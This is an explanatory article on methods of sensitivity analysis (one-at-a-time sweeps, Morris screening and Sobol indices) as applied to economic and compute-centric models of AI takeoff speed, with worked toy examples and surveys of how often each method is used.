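# One-at-a-time and global sensitivity analysis of AI takeoff models

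## What AI takeoff models compute and why their inputs are varied

An AI takeoff model simulates how quickly AI capability, or its economic effect, grows as AI takes over research and other work. Its main output is usually a takeoff speed, meaning the calendar time between two AI milestones. Modellers choose different milestones, so "a three-year takeoff" is hard to interpret unless both are named. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. One takeoff measure in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the time from AI that can replace a project's whole coding staff to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

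Nobody has observed a takeoff, and many of the numbers that go into these models are guesses. The AI Futures Project says it based some of its model's parameter values on data and the rest on intuition. Guesses also go out of date. With its original settings, Davidson's model gave a date of around 2040 for AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with newer data the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

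Modellers therefore rerun their models with different inputs to see how much the answer changes and which inputs change it. The method that takes the least computation is a one-at-a-time sweep, which changes one input from low to high while all the others stay at their best-guess values, called the baseline. Global methods vary all the inputs together. The choice of method limits what an author can conclude.

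### The feedback loop

Most takeoff models are built around a loop in which AI does part of the work of AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI does more of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how strong this loop is, meaning how much more capable the next generation of models would be if today's models became one unit more capable.

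Takeoff models express the strength of the feedback between AI and AI research as elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI speeds up the improvement of algorithms by 0.8%. The effect around the loop is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Modelers then add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which is usually well below 1 because the easy ideas are found first. If the sum exceeds 1, progress keeps accelerating with no extra people or chips. If it is below 1, AI still helps AI research, but the boost fades. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts the loop below this threshold for now. To reach it, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, would have to raise research productivity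 by at least 15%. Since coding agents arrived, the figure has been around 9%, though they find that it is rising.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how economists turn the loop into an equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. The starting point is a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is positive, because ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C, the amount of AI labour is C × A, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this for L raises A to the power 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential when that power is exactly 1 and slower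 when it is below 1. When it is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally; something outside the model would limit growth first.

The equation's form is an assumption too. Ord shows that if A grew at a rate proportional to A × log(A), it would outrun every exponential but never reach infinity in finite time. No choice of λ and β produces this growth, so varying them will not reveal the possibility. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) point out that an analysis leaves unexplored any assumptions the analyst does not vary. This matters in practice for takeoff models. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, its median date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, and the project changed its view more because of changes in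 the modelling than because of new evidence.

### Compute-centric and growth-based models

Takeoff models fall into two overlapping families. In a compute-centric model, the computing power used to train an AI system determines which tasks it can do. The key quantity is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If 2025 algorithms can do with one FLOP (a single arithmetic operation) what took 2020 algorithms ten, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

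A compute-centric simulation runs through the loop in small time steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, converts that into the share of tasks AI can do, adds the AI's work to human research, and updates software, hardware and spending for the next step. The modeller has to supply the conversion from compute to tasks. Davidson's best guess in the Open Philanthropy report is that AI trained with 10^32 effective FLOP could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI trained with 10^36 could do all of them, though both figures are very uncertain.

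Growth-based models come from economics. They describe output and research with production functions, which are formulas that calculate the quantity produced from quantities of labour, machines and ideas. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of the subject to Davidson's report and a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues on when automation could make economic growth explode. More recently, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive, and higher output funds more research. In its simulation, automating all of software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, growth to infinity, within six years. The modellers chose the 100% and 5% as inputs, whereas Davidson's compute-centric model would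 have to calculate them.

Many models belong to both families. *GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, combines a compute-based account of AI development with a growth model in which an imaginary planner decides how much to invest. Davidson's 2023 model also uses growth equations for software and hardware. A model's family matters here mainly because it determines which inputs can be varied. For example, a sweep over the compute needed for full automation requires a model with that input.

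### Returns to research and the CES function

Two inputs appear in both families of models and considerably affect their results. The first is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software or hardware quality doubles with each doubling of cumulative research input. If doubling the research input doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. In the equation above, r for software is λ/β.

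Suppose again that AI does all the research on fixed chips. One doubling of cumulative research multiplies the AI workforce by 2^r. The next doubling needs twice as much work, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long. The threshold is therefore r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time. At r = 1.2 each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before and progress keeps accelerating, while at r = 0.8 each takes 15% more time and progress slows down.

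Existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold of 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects published values including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Of these, only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain why better estimates are hard to produce. Counting published papers misses ideas that language-model researchers borrow from other fields, and counting staff and chips at AI companies misses what those companies learn from universities.

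The second recurring input sits inside the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. This is a formula with one parameter, ρ, for how far one kind of work can replace another. With research compute K and research labour L weighted equally, it reads:

research output = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If K and L both start at 1 and labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed, output can rise at most 4-fold at ρ = −0.5 and 32-fold at ρ = −0.2. The 32-fold ceiling is consistent with the factor of about 30 that Davidson gives for unlimited AI researchers in a later post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* When ρ is zero or above, there is no ceiling. Many papers quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), instead of ρ. Compute and labour are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements, each limiting the other, when it is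 below 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from what four AI companies spent on staff and computing between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw research compute, their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily substitute for compute. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models that compute could support, the same companies and years gave −0.10. This is not statistically different from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The estimates settle little about σ because they rest on only 27 observations and much of the data was imputed, but they show how wide a range a modeller ought to try.

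Whitfill and Wu also derive that if σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, determine whether software progress explodes. If σ is below 1, fixed compute eventually caps useful research effort, and an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. Varying r across ordinary positive values therefore has no effect on whether there is an explosion when σ is held at 0.5, but determines whether there is one when σ is held at 2. When the effect of one input depends on the value of another, the two inputs interact, and a sweep around a single baseline cannot detect the interaction.

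### Uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis

Saltelli and colleagues distinguish uncertainty analysis from sensitivity analysis, which modellers often confuse. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the output varies given what is unknown about the inputs, while sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs cause that variation. Saltelli and colleagues note that people in economics commonly use "sensitivity analysis" to mean checking whether a result survives different modelling choices, and they attribute this partly to an influential 1985 paper called "Sensitivity analysis would help". Takeoff modelling borrows heavily from economics, so the name given to an analysis doesn't reliably indicate which kind it is.

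Tadepalli answers both questions separately for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Tadepalli gives each of six inputs a range and draws 200,000 random combinations, a procedure called Monte Carlo analysis. An explosion occurs in 49% of the draws. This uncertainty analysis does not show which input is responsible for the result.

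For the sensitivity analysis, Tadepalli calculates the share of the outcome's variance that would disappear, on average, if one learned a single input's true value. Learning the growth rate of AI efficiency, roughly how fast the compute needed for a given task is falling, would remove 45%. Learning the growth rate of research input would remove 11%, and no other single input would remove more than 2%. Learning all five inputs other than efficiency growth would remove 24%. Because Tadepalli draws the inputs independently, the remaining 31% must come from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs. One such interaction arises because an explosion in the model requires efficiency to grow faster than research input, so the effect of fast efficiency growth depends on how fast research input grew.

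### Five kinds of conclusion

Authors who vary the inputs of a takeoff model draw five kinds of conclusion from the results. Each kind needs different evidence, and the published analyses discussed below are judged against this list.

1. A ranking of inputs. The Open Philanthropy report, for instance, lists seven inputs in order of their importance for takeoff speed, with the compute needed to train AI for all cognitive tasks at the top. A ranking needs evidence that the order holds across the plausible values of the other inputs, since an order found at one baseline may change at another.

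2. A claim that an input can be ignored. Saltelli and colleagues call this factor fixing: the analyst sets the input to some convenient value and stops worrying about it. The evidence has to show that the input does almost nothing anywhere in its range, alone or in combination. In Tadepalli's results, learning the growth rate of the length of task AI can complete would remove 0.00 of the variance. That figure by itself would not justify dropping the input, because it leaves out interactions. (Tadepalli does not propose dropping it.)

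3. A claim that a result is robust. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of growth models, use the word for the finding that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth, even without automated research. A single plausible counterexample is enough to sink such a claim. The author needs to have looked for one among unusual combinations of inputs, and among different equations as well.

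4. A probability distribution. Davidson's 10,000 random runs give a median takeoff of 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs that reach full automation by 2100 taking under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. This kind of conclusion requires no ranking. It stands or falls with the ranges the author gave the inputs and with the author's assumptions about which inputs tend to be high or low together. Tadepalli is careful on this point and declines to call 49% the probability of an explosion, since the input ranges only span the published evidence.

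5. Advice on what to research next. Tadepalli recommends measuring efficiency progress in the most advanced models. Here the relevant number is the expected drop in uncertainty from learning one input while the others stay unknown, which is what the 45% measures. The advice also depends on whether anyone can measure the input well, and no run of the model will establish that. Ho and Whitfill reach their own recommendation, controlled experiments on how far software progress depends on data and compute, by looking at the weaknesses of the existing data rather than by varying a model's inputs.

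## How one-at-a-time sweeps, Morris screening and Sobol indices work

All three methods treat a model as a function that turns k uncertain inputs, X₁ to X_k, into one output, Y, such as takeoff speed. The analyst gives each input a range, picks combinations of values to run, and summarises the outputs as a few numbers per input. The methods differ in which combinations they run and how they summarise the outputs. These differences determine which of the five kinds of conclusion each method can support.

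### One-at-a-time sweeps

A one-at-a-time sweep (OAT) starts with a run at the baseline. The analyst moves the first input to its low value and runs the model, moves it to its high value and runs the model again, then puts it back and goes on to the next input. This takes 2k + 1 runs, or 21 for a model with ten inputs. The swing of input i is:

swing_i = Y(X_i high, the rest at baseline) − Y(X_i low, the rest at baseline)

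Saltelli and colleagues give a version that divides the swing by the distance between the low and high values, so that it measures the change in output per unit of input. The two versions can rank inputs differently, because an input with a steep effect and a narrow range has a large slope but a small swing. The undivided swing is better for finding which uncertainty matters most, since it reflects how uncertain each input is. However, it also makes the ranking depend on the choice of low and high values. If one input runs from its 10th to its 90th percentile and another from its 1st to its 99th, the wider percentile range inflates the second input's swing relative to the first.

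Authors usually present the swings in a tornado chart, which has one horizontal bar per input, with the longest at the top. In *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, a review of models that value the freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment, Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) point out that a tornado chart can't show curved relationships because it has only two points per input. If an output rises and then falls as an input increases, the low and high values can give nearly the same output even though it changes a great deal in between.

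A spider chart fixes this by plotting the output at several values of each input. However, it varies each input by the same percentages, which Kozlova and Yeomans say is rarely realistic. In a takeoff model, a 50% change is tiny for the compute needed to train an AI, which is uncertain by orders of magnitude, but large for the returns to research.

Some authors vary two inputs at a time and show the results as a heat map. This shows how the two inputs interact, but ten inputs make 45 pairs, and testing every combination of five values per input takes 25 runs per pair, or 1,125 in total. The heat maps also don't show interactions among three or more inputs. Scenario analysis changes several inputs at once, in a few hand-picked combinations, so it is unclear which input caused the difference in results. Kozlova and Yeomans class both as local methods, meaning they explore only part of the range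 of possible inputs.

### The sphere inside the cube

A one-at-a-time sweep changes at most one input from its baseline in each run, so it can't detect interactions, which appear only when at least two inputs change. Suppose Y = X₁ × X₂, where both inputs range from −1 to 1 and have a baseline of 0. Every run in the sweep gives Y = 0, so neither input seems to matter, even though Y can take any value from −1 to 1.

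Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, made a geometric argument out of this weakness. Rescale each input so that its range has length 1. All the possible combinations of inputs then form a cube with k dimensions (a square when k is 2), and the baseline sits at its centre. No run in the sweep is more than ½ away from the centre, so every run lies on or inside the sphere that just touches the cube's faces. The corners, where several inputs take extreme values together, are outside the sphere. The sphere's share of the cube's volume is:

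share = π^(k/2) / (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. The share is 79% with two inputs, 52% with three, 16% with five and 0.25% with ten. Puy, Bacon and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence*, did the calculation for two models of the world's water. It came to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the one with 30 parameters and 4 × 10⁻²⁴ for the one with 44. Even these figures flatter OAT, whose runs lie along a thin cross inside the sphere. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls the ten-input figure "a very generous upper bound".

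It is easy to read too much into these percentages. A thin cross has no volume in any number of dimensions, but neither does a finite set of random points, so volume can't be what separates a good set of runs from a bad one. The important question is whether the runs near the centre allow the analyst to predict what happens in the corners. They do if the model is additive, meaning that Y is a sum of separate functions of single inputs. The analyst can then add up the separate changes from the baseline to get the output anywhere in the cube. (Saltelli and colleagues exempt only linear models, a narrower class, because a two-point swing also goes wrong when the effect of an input is curved.)

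Takeoff models are generally not additive, because their feedback loops multiply inputs together and the returns to research interact with the elasticity of substitution. The amount of interaction depends on the scale on which the output is measured. A model that only multiplies its inputs is additive in the logarithm of its output, so measuring takeoff speed in orders of magnitude instead of years can remove some interactions.

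The same weakness affects estimates of uncertainty. Some modelers take the smallest and largest outputs in a sweep as the model's range of uncertainty. Saltelli and colleagues note that this ignores the extra spread when two or more inputs are at their extremes together. If five inputs can each shorten a takeoff by a year, the shortest takeoff in the sweep is one year below the baseline. If their effects add, changing all five together would shorten it by five years.

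### What one-at-a-time sweeps are good for

OAT needs few model runs, and its results are easy to read because any change in the output must come from the one input that moved. The model is also less likely to crash near the baseline than at an unusual combination of extreme values. Saltelli and colleagues, however, recommend global methods partly because they make models crash, which exposes coding errors.

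Another advantage is that a sweep doesn't require a probability distribution for each input. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) mentions this in a guide to choosing a method, but notes that local methods describe the model only around one chosen point. An author who has little idea how likely an input's values are may reasonably prefer not to invent a distribution.

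A sweep also shows exactly how much the result changes when one input changes and the others stay at the author's best guesses. For example, it shows how much shorter the takeoff would be if research were twice as productive. No global method answers that question better, but this swing is not a reliable measure of how important the input is in general.

The published defences of OAT that accept its main limitation are modest. *The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper by Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), describes local analysis as simple, intuitive and appropriate in very specific circumstances. *An integrated modelling approach for targeted degradation*, a pharmacology paper, states that a local analysis is useful and unbiased only if confidence in the fixed values is high. This condition is hard to meet in takeoff modelling because many of the fixed values are guesses.

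*Eight quick tips for data-model integration in ecology* objects to global methods because a random draw of all the inputs may describe a system that could not exist, such as an animal with a mouse's lifespan and an elephant's appetite. This is a good reason to draw related inputs together (a separate section covers correlated inputs in Davidson's model). It is a weak argument for OAT, because a sweep that moves one input to its extreme and leaves a closely related one at the baseline can produce an equally impossible combination.

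### Morris screening

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed changing one input at a time by a small step, and repeating this from many starting points. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) describes and improves the method. Two of its usual symbols have other meanings in takeoff models. In Morris screening, r is the number of starting points, not the returns to research, and σ is a standard deviation, not the elasticity of substitution.

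The analyst rescales each input to run from 0 to 1 and divides it into p levels. With p = 4 these are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The procedure is then:

1. Pick a random starting point on this grid and run the model.
2. Move one input by a step Δ and run the model again. Morris's suggested step is p/[2(p − 1)], which is ⅔ with four levels.
3. Without going back, move another input, and continue in random order until every input has moved once. This path takes k + 1 runs.
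4. Repeat from r different starting points, usually between 10 and 50.

The total cost is r(k + 1) runs, so a model with ten inputs needs between 110 and 550. Each step gives one elementary effect, which is the change in output divided by the size of the step:

d_i(X) = [Y(X₁, …, X_i + Δ, …, X_k) − Y(X₁, …, X_i, …, X_k)] / Δ

Each input has r elementary effects, which the analyst summarises by their standard deviation, σ_i, and the mean of their absolute values, μ*_i. Morris originally used the ordinary mean, but positive and negative effects can cancel out and make an important input seem unimportant. When Y = X₁ × X₂, for example, raising X₁ increases Y if X₂ is positive and reduces it if X₂ is negative, so the ordinary mean of X₁'s effects is around zero. Campolongo and colleagues introduced μ* to prevent this cancellation.

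If μ* is close to zero, the input had almost no effect anywhere the analyst tried. A large μ* with σ close to zero means the input has about the same effect everywhere, as in a linear model. A large σ means the effect varies from place to place. This could be because the input interacts with others or because its own effect is curved. Morris screening doesn't distinguish between these, so a large σ alone doesn't prove interaction.

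Morris screening is also too coarse to separate inputs of similar importance. Campolongo and colleagues tried it with ten starting points on a test function whose true sensitivities they could calculate. In one test, three groups of inputs had true total Sobol indices of 0.44, 0.43 and 0.39. The method correctly rated them about equally important but put the last two in the wrong order. In another test, it easily identified the one important group.

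The starting points and the step size affect the results too. Campolongo and colleagues recommend generating 500 to 1,000 candidate paths and running the model only on the ten or so that are farthest apart, which covers the cube better without extra model runs. Razavi and colleagues warn that step size can have a profound influence, which modellers generally overlook. Takeoff models have thresholds, such as the point where software progress starts to accelerate by itself. If a threshold is in the middle of an input's range, a step of ⅔ always crosses it, whereas a step of 0.05 usually misses it but occasionally crosses it and produces an enormous elementary effect.

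### Sobol indices

Morris screening measures how much the output changes per step. Ilya Sobol' published a method in 1993 that instead divides up the output's variance. It requires a probability distribution for each input, and the standard version assumes that the inputs are independent.

The derivation begins by splitting the model into pieces:

Y = f₀ + Σ f_i(X_i) + Σ f_ij(X_i, X_j) + … + f_12…k(X₁, …, X_k)

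The constant f₀ is the average output, E[Y]. The function f_i is E[Y|X_i] − f₀, which is how far the average output moves when X_i is known. The function f_ij is whatever knowing X_i and X_j together adds beyond their separate effects, E[Y|X_i, X_j] − f_i − f_j − f₀, and so on for larger groups. Each piece averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. When the inputs are independent, it follows that the pieces are uncorrelated, and so their variances add up:

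Var(Y) = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + … + V_12…k

where V_i = Var(E[Y|X_i]) and V_ij = Var(E[Y|X_i, X_j]) − V_i − V_j. Dividing by Var(Y) turns each term into a share of the total, and the shares sum to 1.

The first-order Sobol index is the share due to one input alone:

S_i = Var(E[Y|X_i]) / Var(Y)

Imagine fixing X_i at one value and averaging the output over all the other inputs, then repeating this for many other values of X_i. If the average barely changes, S_i is small. S_i is also the fraction of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X_i. Some values could increase the variance instead. For example, learning that compute and labour substitute easily for each other could leave a person less sure whether software progress will explode, because the answer would then depend on the returns to research. *A new sample-based algorithms to compute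 the total sensitivity index* (Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017) explains that fixing an input at one particular value can have this effect, but the variance averaged over all the input's values can't exceed the original variance.

A model with ten inputs has 1,023 terms in its decomposition, including 45 for pairs, and analysts rarely calculate them all. They use the total Sobol index to collect every term that involves a given input:

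T_i = E[Var(Y|X_~i)] / Var(Y) = 1 − Var(E[Y|X_~i]) / Var(Y)

Here X_~i stands for all the inputs except X_i. The total index is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if someone knew everything except X_i. With three inputs:

T₁ = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃

The gap T_i − S_i is therefore the share of variance due to interactions involving X_i. In an additive model, every gap is zero and the first-order indices sum to 1. When they sum to less than 1, the shortfall is the share due to all interactions. The total indices then sum to more than 1, because an interaction between two inputs counts towards both of their total indices. For Y = X₁ × X₂, with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1.

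### Two random matrices

Calculating S_i directly from its definition would mean running the model on, say, a thousand random draws of the other inputs for each of a thousand values of X_i. With ten inputs, that makes ten million runs. Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues describe a scheme that estimates the total index with far fewer runs, and one more matrix of runs gives the first-order index as well.

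The analyst draws two matrices of random inputs, A and B, each with N rows and k columns, where every row is one complete set of inputs. For each input i, the analyst makes a hybrid matrix by copying A and replacing column i with column i of B. The model runs once on every row of A, B and the k hybrids, for a total of N(k + 2) runs.

A row of A and the same row of hybrid i agree on every input except X_i, so any difference between their outputs is due to X_i. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws is their variance, which gives:

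T_i ≈ (1/2N) × Σ [Y(row of A) − Y(row of hybrid i)]² / Var(Y)

A row of B and the same row of hybrid i agree only on X_i, so their outputs covary only to the extent that X_i has an effect by itself. Dividing this covariance by Var(Y) estimates S_i. An analyst who wants only the total indices can skip the runs on B, which leaves N(k + 1) model runs.

With ten inputs and N = 1,000, both sets of indices take 12,000 runs. That is a little over three hours for a model that runs in a second, but 500 days on a single machine for one that takes an hour. Morris's measures can take far fewer runs. For a test function with 20 inputs, Campolongo and colleagues estimated them with as few as 210 runs, compared with 21,504 for the total indices.

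A modeller who has already done a Monte Carlo analysis can estimate first-order indices with little extra computation. The modeller plots the output against one input and fits a smooth curve through the points. The variance of the curve divided by the variance of the output estimates S_i. Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues recommend this as an efficient method, and the number of runs doesn't increase with the number of inputs. It doesn't work for total indices, because they require pairs of runs that differ in only one input, and random draws almost never produce such pairs. Still, computing time is no reason for a modeller with thousands of random runs to rank inputs by a tornado chart alone. Kozlova and Yeomans say that a Monte Carlo simulation without any such follow-up is not strictly global sensitivity analysis.

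### Convergence and awkward outputs

Sobol indices are estimated from samples, and the N needed for a good estimate varies by model. Analysts usually double N until the indices stop changing. They can also bootstrap the indices without new model runs, by resampling the N rows with replacement many times, recalculating the indices each time and reporting the range that covers 95% of the results. If the intervals for two inputs overlap a lot, their ranking is uncertain. When inputs are independent, true indices are never negative, a first-order index never exceeds the corresponding total index, and first-order indices never sum to more than 1. Small violations of these rules are common and come from sampling noise, but large ones mean that N is too small or the code is wrong.

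Estimates converge faster when A and B come from a quasi-random sequence, a list of points designed to fill the cube more evenly than ordinary random draws. Sobol' also devised the best-known of these sequences, so a paper that uses "Sobol sampling" may not calculate Sobol indices.

If most runs of a takeoff model give a takeoff of two or three years and a few give eighty, the few slow runs account for most of the variance, and the Sobol indices mainly describe what makes a takeoff extremely slow. Taking the logarithm of the years helps with this long tail. It doesn't help with runs in which AI never reaches the later milestone, because they have no takeoff speed to analyse.

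Kozlova and Yeomans describe two alternatives to variance-based methods. Moment-independent methods measure how much the whole distribution of outputs changes when one input is fixed. They suit skewed outputs, but their results are harder to interpret. In Monte Carlo filtering, the analyst sorts the runs into two groups, such as takeoffs of under a year and all others, and looks for inputs whose values differ between the groups. A run that never reaches the milestone can go in the second group.

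### The radial design

In the matrix scheme, each row of A and the corresponding row of each hybrid form a small one-at-a-time sweep from a random baseline. The row of A is the baseline, and each hybrid row changes only one input. Campolongo, Saltelli and Cariboni (2011), in *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis*, call this pattern a radial design because the steps all start from the same point. An ordinary sweep is a radial design with a single baseline.

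They found that radial designs also work better for Morris screening than paths in which each step starts where the last one ended. An analyst can therefore use the same runs to calculate both μ*, from the average absolute change per unit of step, and the total index, from the average squared change. They suggest starting with a few wheels to screen out unimportant inputs and adding more if the remaining inputs need exact figures. For a takeoff modeller who already has code for a tornado chart, the smallest worthwhile upgrade is to rerun it from twenty or so random baselines and see whether the order of the bars changes.

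### Matching the method to the conclusion

The table gives the number of runs for a model with ten inputs, using N = 1,000 for Sobol indices.

| Question | Measure | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| What if one input were different and the best guesses for the rest were right? | OAT swing | 21 |
| Is it safe to fix an input at any convenient value? | Morris μ*, or total index | 110–550, or 11,000 |
| Which single input is most worth learning? | First-order index | 12,000, or an existing Monte Carlo sample |
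| How much of the variance involves an input's interactions? | Total index minus first-order index | 12,000 |

An input with a total index of zero is safe to ignore within the ranges and distributions used, and a very small μ* is good evidence of the same. A first-order index of zero is not enough, as the example of Y = X₁ × X₂ shows. A small bar on a tornado chart is even weaker evidence, because it describes the input's effect around a single baseline.

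The first-order index is the right measure for deciding what to research next. Tadepalli's 45% for the growth rate of AI efficiency is a first-order index. If one project would settle two inputs together, the right measure is S_i + S_j + S_ij, which can be much larger than S_i + S_j.

Ranking inputs in general is harder, because first-order and total Sobol indices can put them in different orders and both orders are correct. An author who ranks inputs by "importance" has to say what the ranking is for. None of these measures tests whether a conclusion is robust, which requires searching the individual runs for counterexamples. A one-at-a-time sweep may find one, but a sweep that finds none has checked only runs in which a single input differs from its baseline.

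The choice of global method seems to matter less than the choice of input ranges. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2025) reports that various global methods mostly ranked the inputs alike when applied to three simulators of differing complexity. Every method depended critically on the input ranges, and more sampling will not correct a range that is too narrow.

### How common one-at-a-time sweeps are

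Estimates of how many modellers rely on OAT vary widely, partly because researchers count in different ways. According to a keyword search that Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues cite, only 4% of papers with a sensitivity analysis in 2014 used global methods. Andrea Saltelli described the other 96% as seriously flawed in *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), an article for the university news site UABDivulga.

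Saltelli and colleagues later read 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 in 19 subject areas and found that global methods were more common than keyword searches had suggested. Of these papers, 34% used OAT for sensitivity analysis, 41% used global methods, and 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that keyword searches miss simple global methods such as scatterplots, and that highly cited papers should be better than average.

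Saltelli and colleagues found that 57 of the 280 papers (20%) varied one input at a time in a clearly nonlinear model. In another 125 papers, they couldn't determine either the method or whether the model was linear. Counting those papers as flawed too raises the share to 65%, and excluding them from the total makes it 37%. The 20% is the firmest figure because it rests only on cases the reviewers could judge.

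The economics and finance papers in the sample did worse than those in most other fields. Of the 18 papers, eight used OAT for sensitivity analysis and five used global methods. Papers in this field and in medicine often used Monte Carlo runs to analyze uncertainty but OAT to analyze sensitivity, so they published a local ranking even though they already had the random runs needed for a global one.

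Newer surveys suggest slow change. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues searched 16,513 documents for *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (2024) and found global methods in roughly a fifth. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 papers on real options and found that they relied heavily on OAT and used global methods very little. In water modelling, Puy and colleagues read 978 papers that mentioned uncertainty or sensitivity prominently. Only 30% contained a technical sensitivity analysis, which typically varied just seven inputs. Water modellers tended to use global methods when fitting a model to data and OAT when studying its predictions.

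Saltelli, a leading advocate of global methods, co-wrote all these surveys except the one by Kozlova and Yeomans, so the verdicts come largely from one side. The counts are less open to dispute than the label "flawed". Not all specialists share the advocates' view. Of the 35 papers on sensitivity analysis methods in the 2019 review, 24 recommended global ones, and a small but significant share still recommended OAT.

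Saltelli and colleagues' explanations for the persistence of OAT include a lack of statistical training and the habit of copying influential papers. Another, from the economist Edward Leamer, is that a global analysis carries all the uncertainty in the inputs through to the output, and the resulting range may be too wide to support any conclusion. Leamer suggests that modellers who expect this may be tempted to narrow the input ranges until the result looks credible. They can do this just as easily with a global method as with a sweep.

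## Two small takeoff calculations analysed by each method

The two calculations below are illustrations, not forecasts. Each has two inputs with two possible values each, so readers can check the numbers by hand. A one-at-a-time (OAT) sweep ranks the inputs correctly in the first calculation, but its results in the second depend entirely on the baseline.

### Gap times pace

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy includes a toy model that ignores the effects of AI automation. Going from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them takes 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute. The largest training run grows by about half an OOM a year, or one OOM every two years, so:

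takeoff time = gap in OOMs × years per OOM = 4 × 2 = 8 years

Now suppose the gap is equally likely to be 2 or 6 OOMs, and the pace is equally likely to be 1 or 3 years per OOM. Each input's standard deviation is then half its mean. Assume the inputs are independent, although in Davidson's report a smaller gap tends to go with a faster pace. The four equally likely takeoffs last 2, 6, 6 and 18 years, with a mean of 8 and a variance of 36.

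In a sweep from the baseline of 4 OOMs and 2 years per OOM, changing the gap from low to high lengthens the takeoff from 4 years to 12. Changing the pace has the same effect, so the two inputs rank equally, each with a swing of 8 years.

The Sobol indices agree. The average takeoff is 4 years when the gap is small and 12 when it is large. Those two averages have a variance of 16, and the total variance is 36, so the gap's first-order index is 16/36, or 0.44. The pace has the same first-order index, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 4/36, or 0.11. Each total index is therefore 20/36, or 0.56.

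Rewriting the product shows why the sweep can't detect the interaction:

takeoff time = 8 + 2 × (gap − 4) + 4 × (pace − 2) + (gap − 4) × (pace − 2)

The last term, the interaction, is zero in every run of the sweep. It adds 2 years when both inputs are high or both are low, and subtracts 2 when one is high and the other low. Adding the separate effects gives a range of 0 to 16 years, while the true range is 2 to 18.

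Morris screening detects the interaction between the gap and the pace. With two levels per input, each step covers the whole range. The elementary effect of the gap is 4 years at the fast pace and 12 at the slow one, so its mean is 8 and its standard deviation is 4. Because each input has only two levels, that spread must come from interaction rather than curvature.

OAT also ranks the inputs correctly when they differ in importance. If the pace is either 1.5 or 2.5 years per OOM, its swing falls to 4 years and its first-order index to 0.19, while the gap keeps its swing of 8 years and has an index of 0.76. *Higher order Sobol' indices* (Owen, Dick and Chen, 2013) shows that the importance of each input to a product depends on its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. So OAT, first-order indices and total indices all rank the inputs of a product in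 the same order, as long as the inputs are independent and have positive means, the baseline is at those means, and the low and high values of every input are the same number of standard deviations from its mean.

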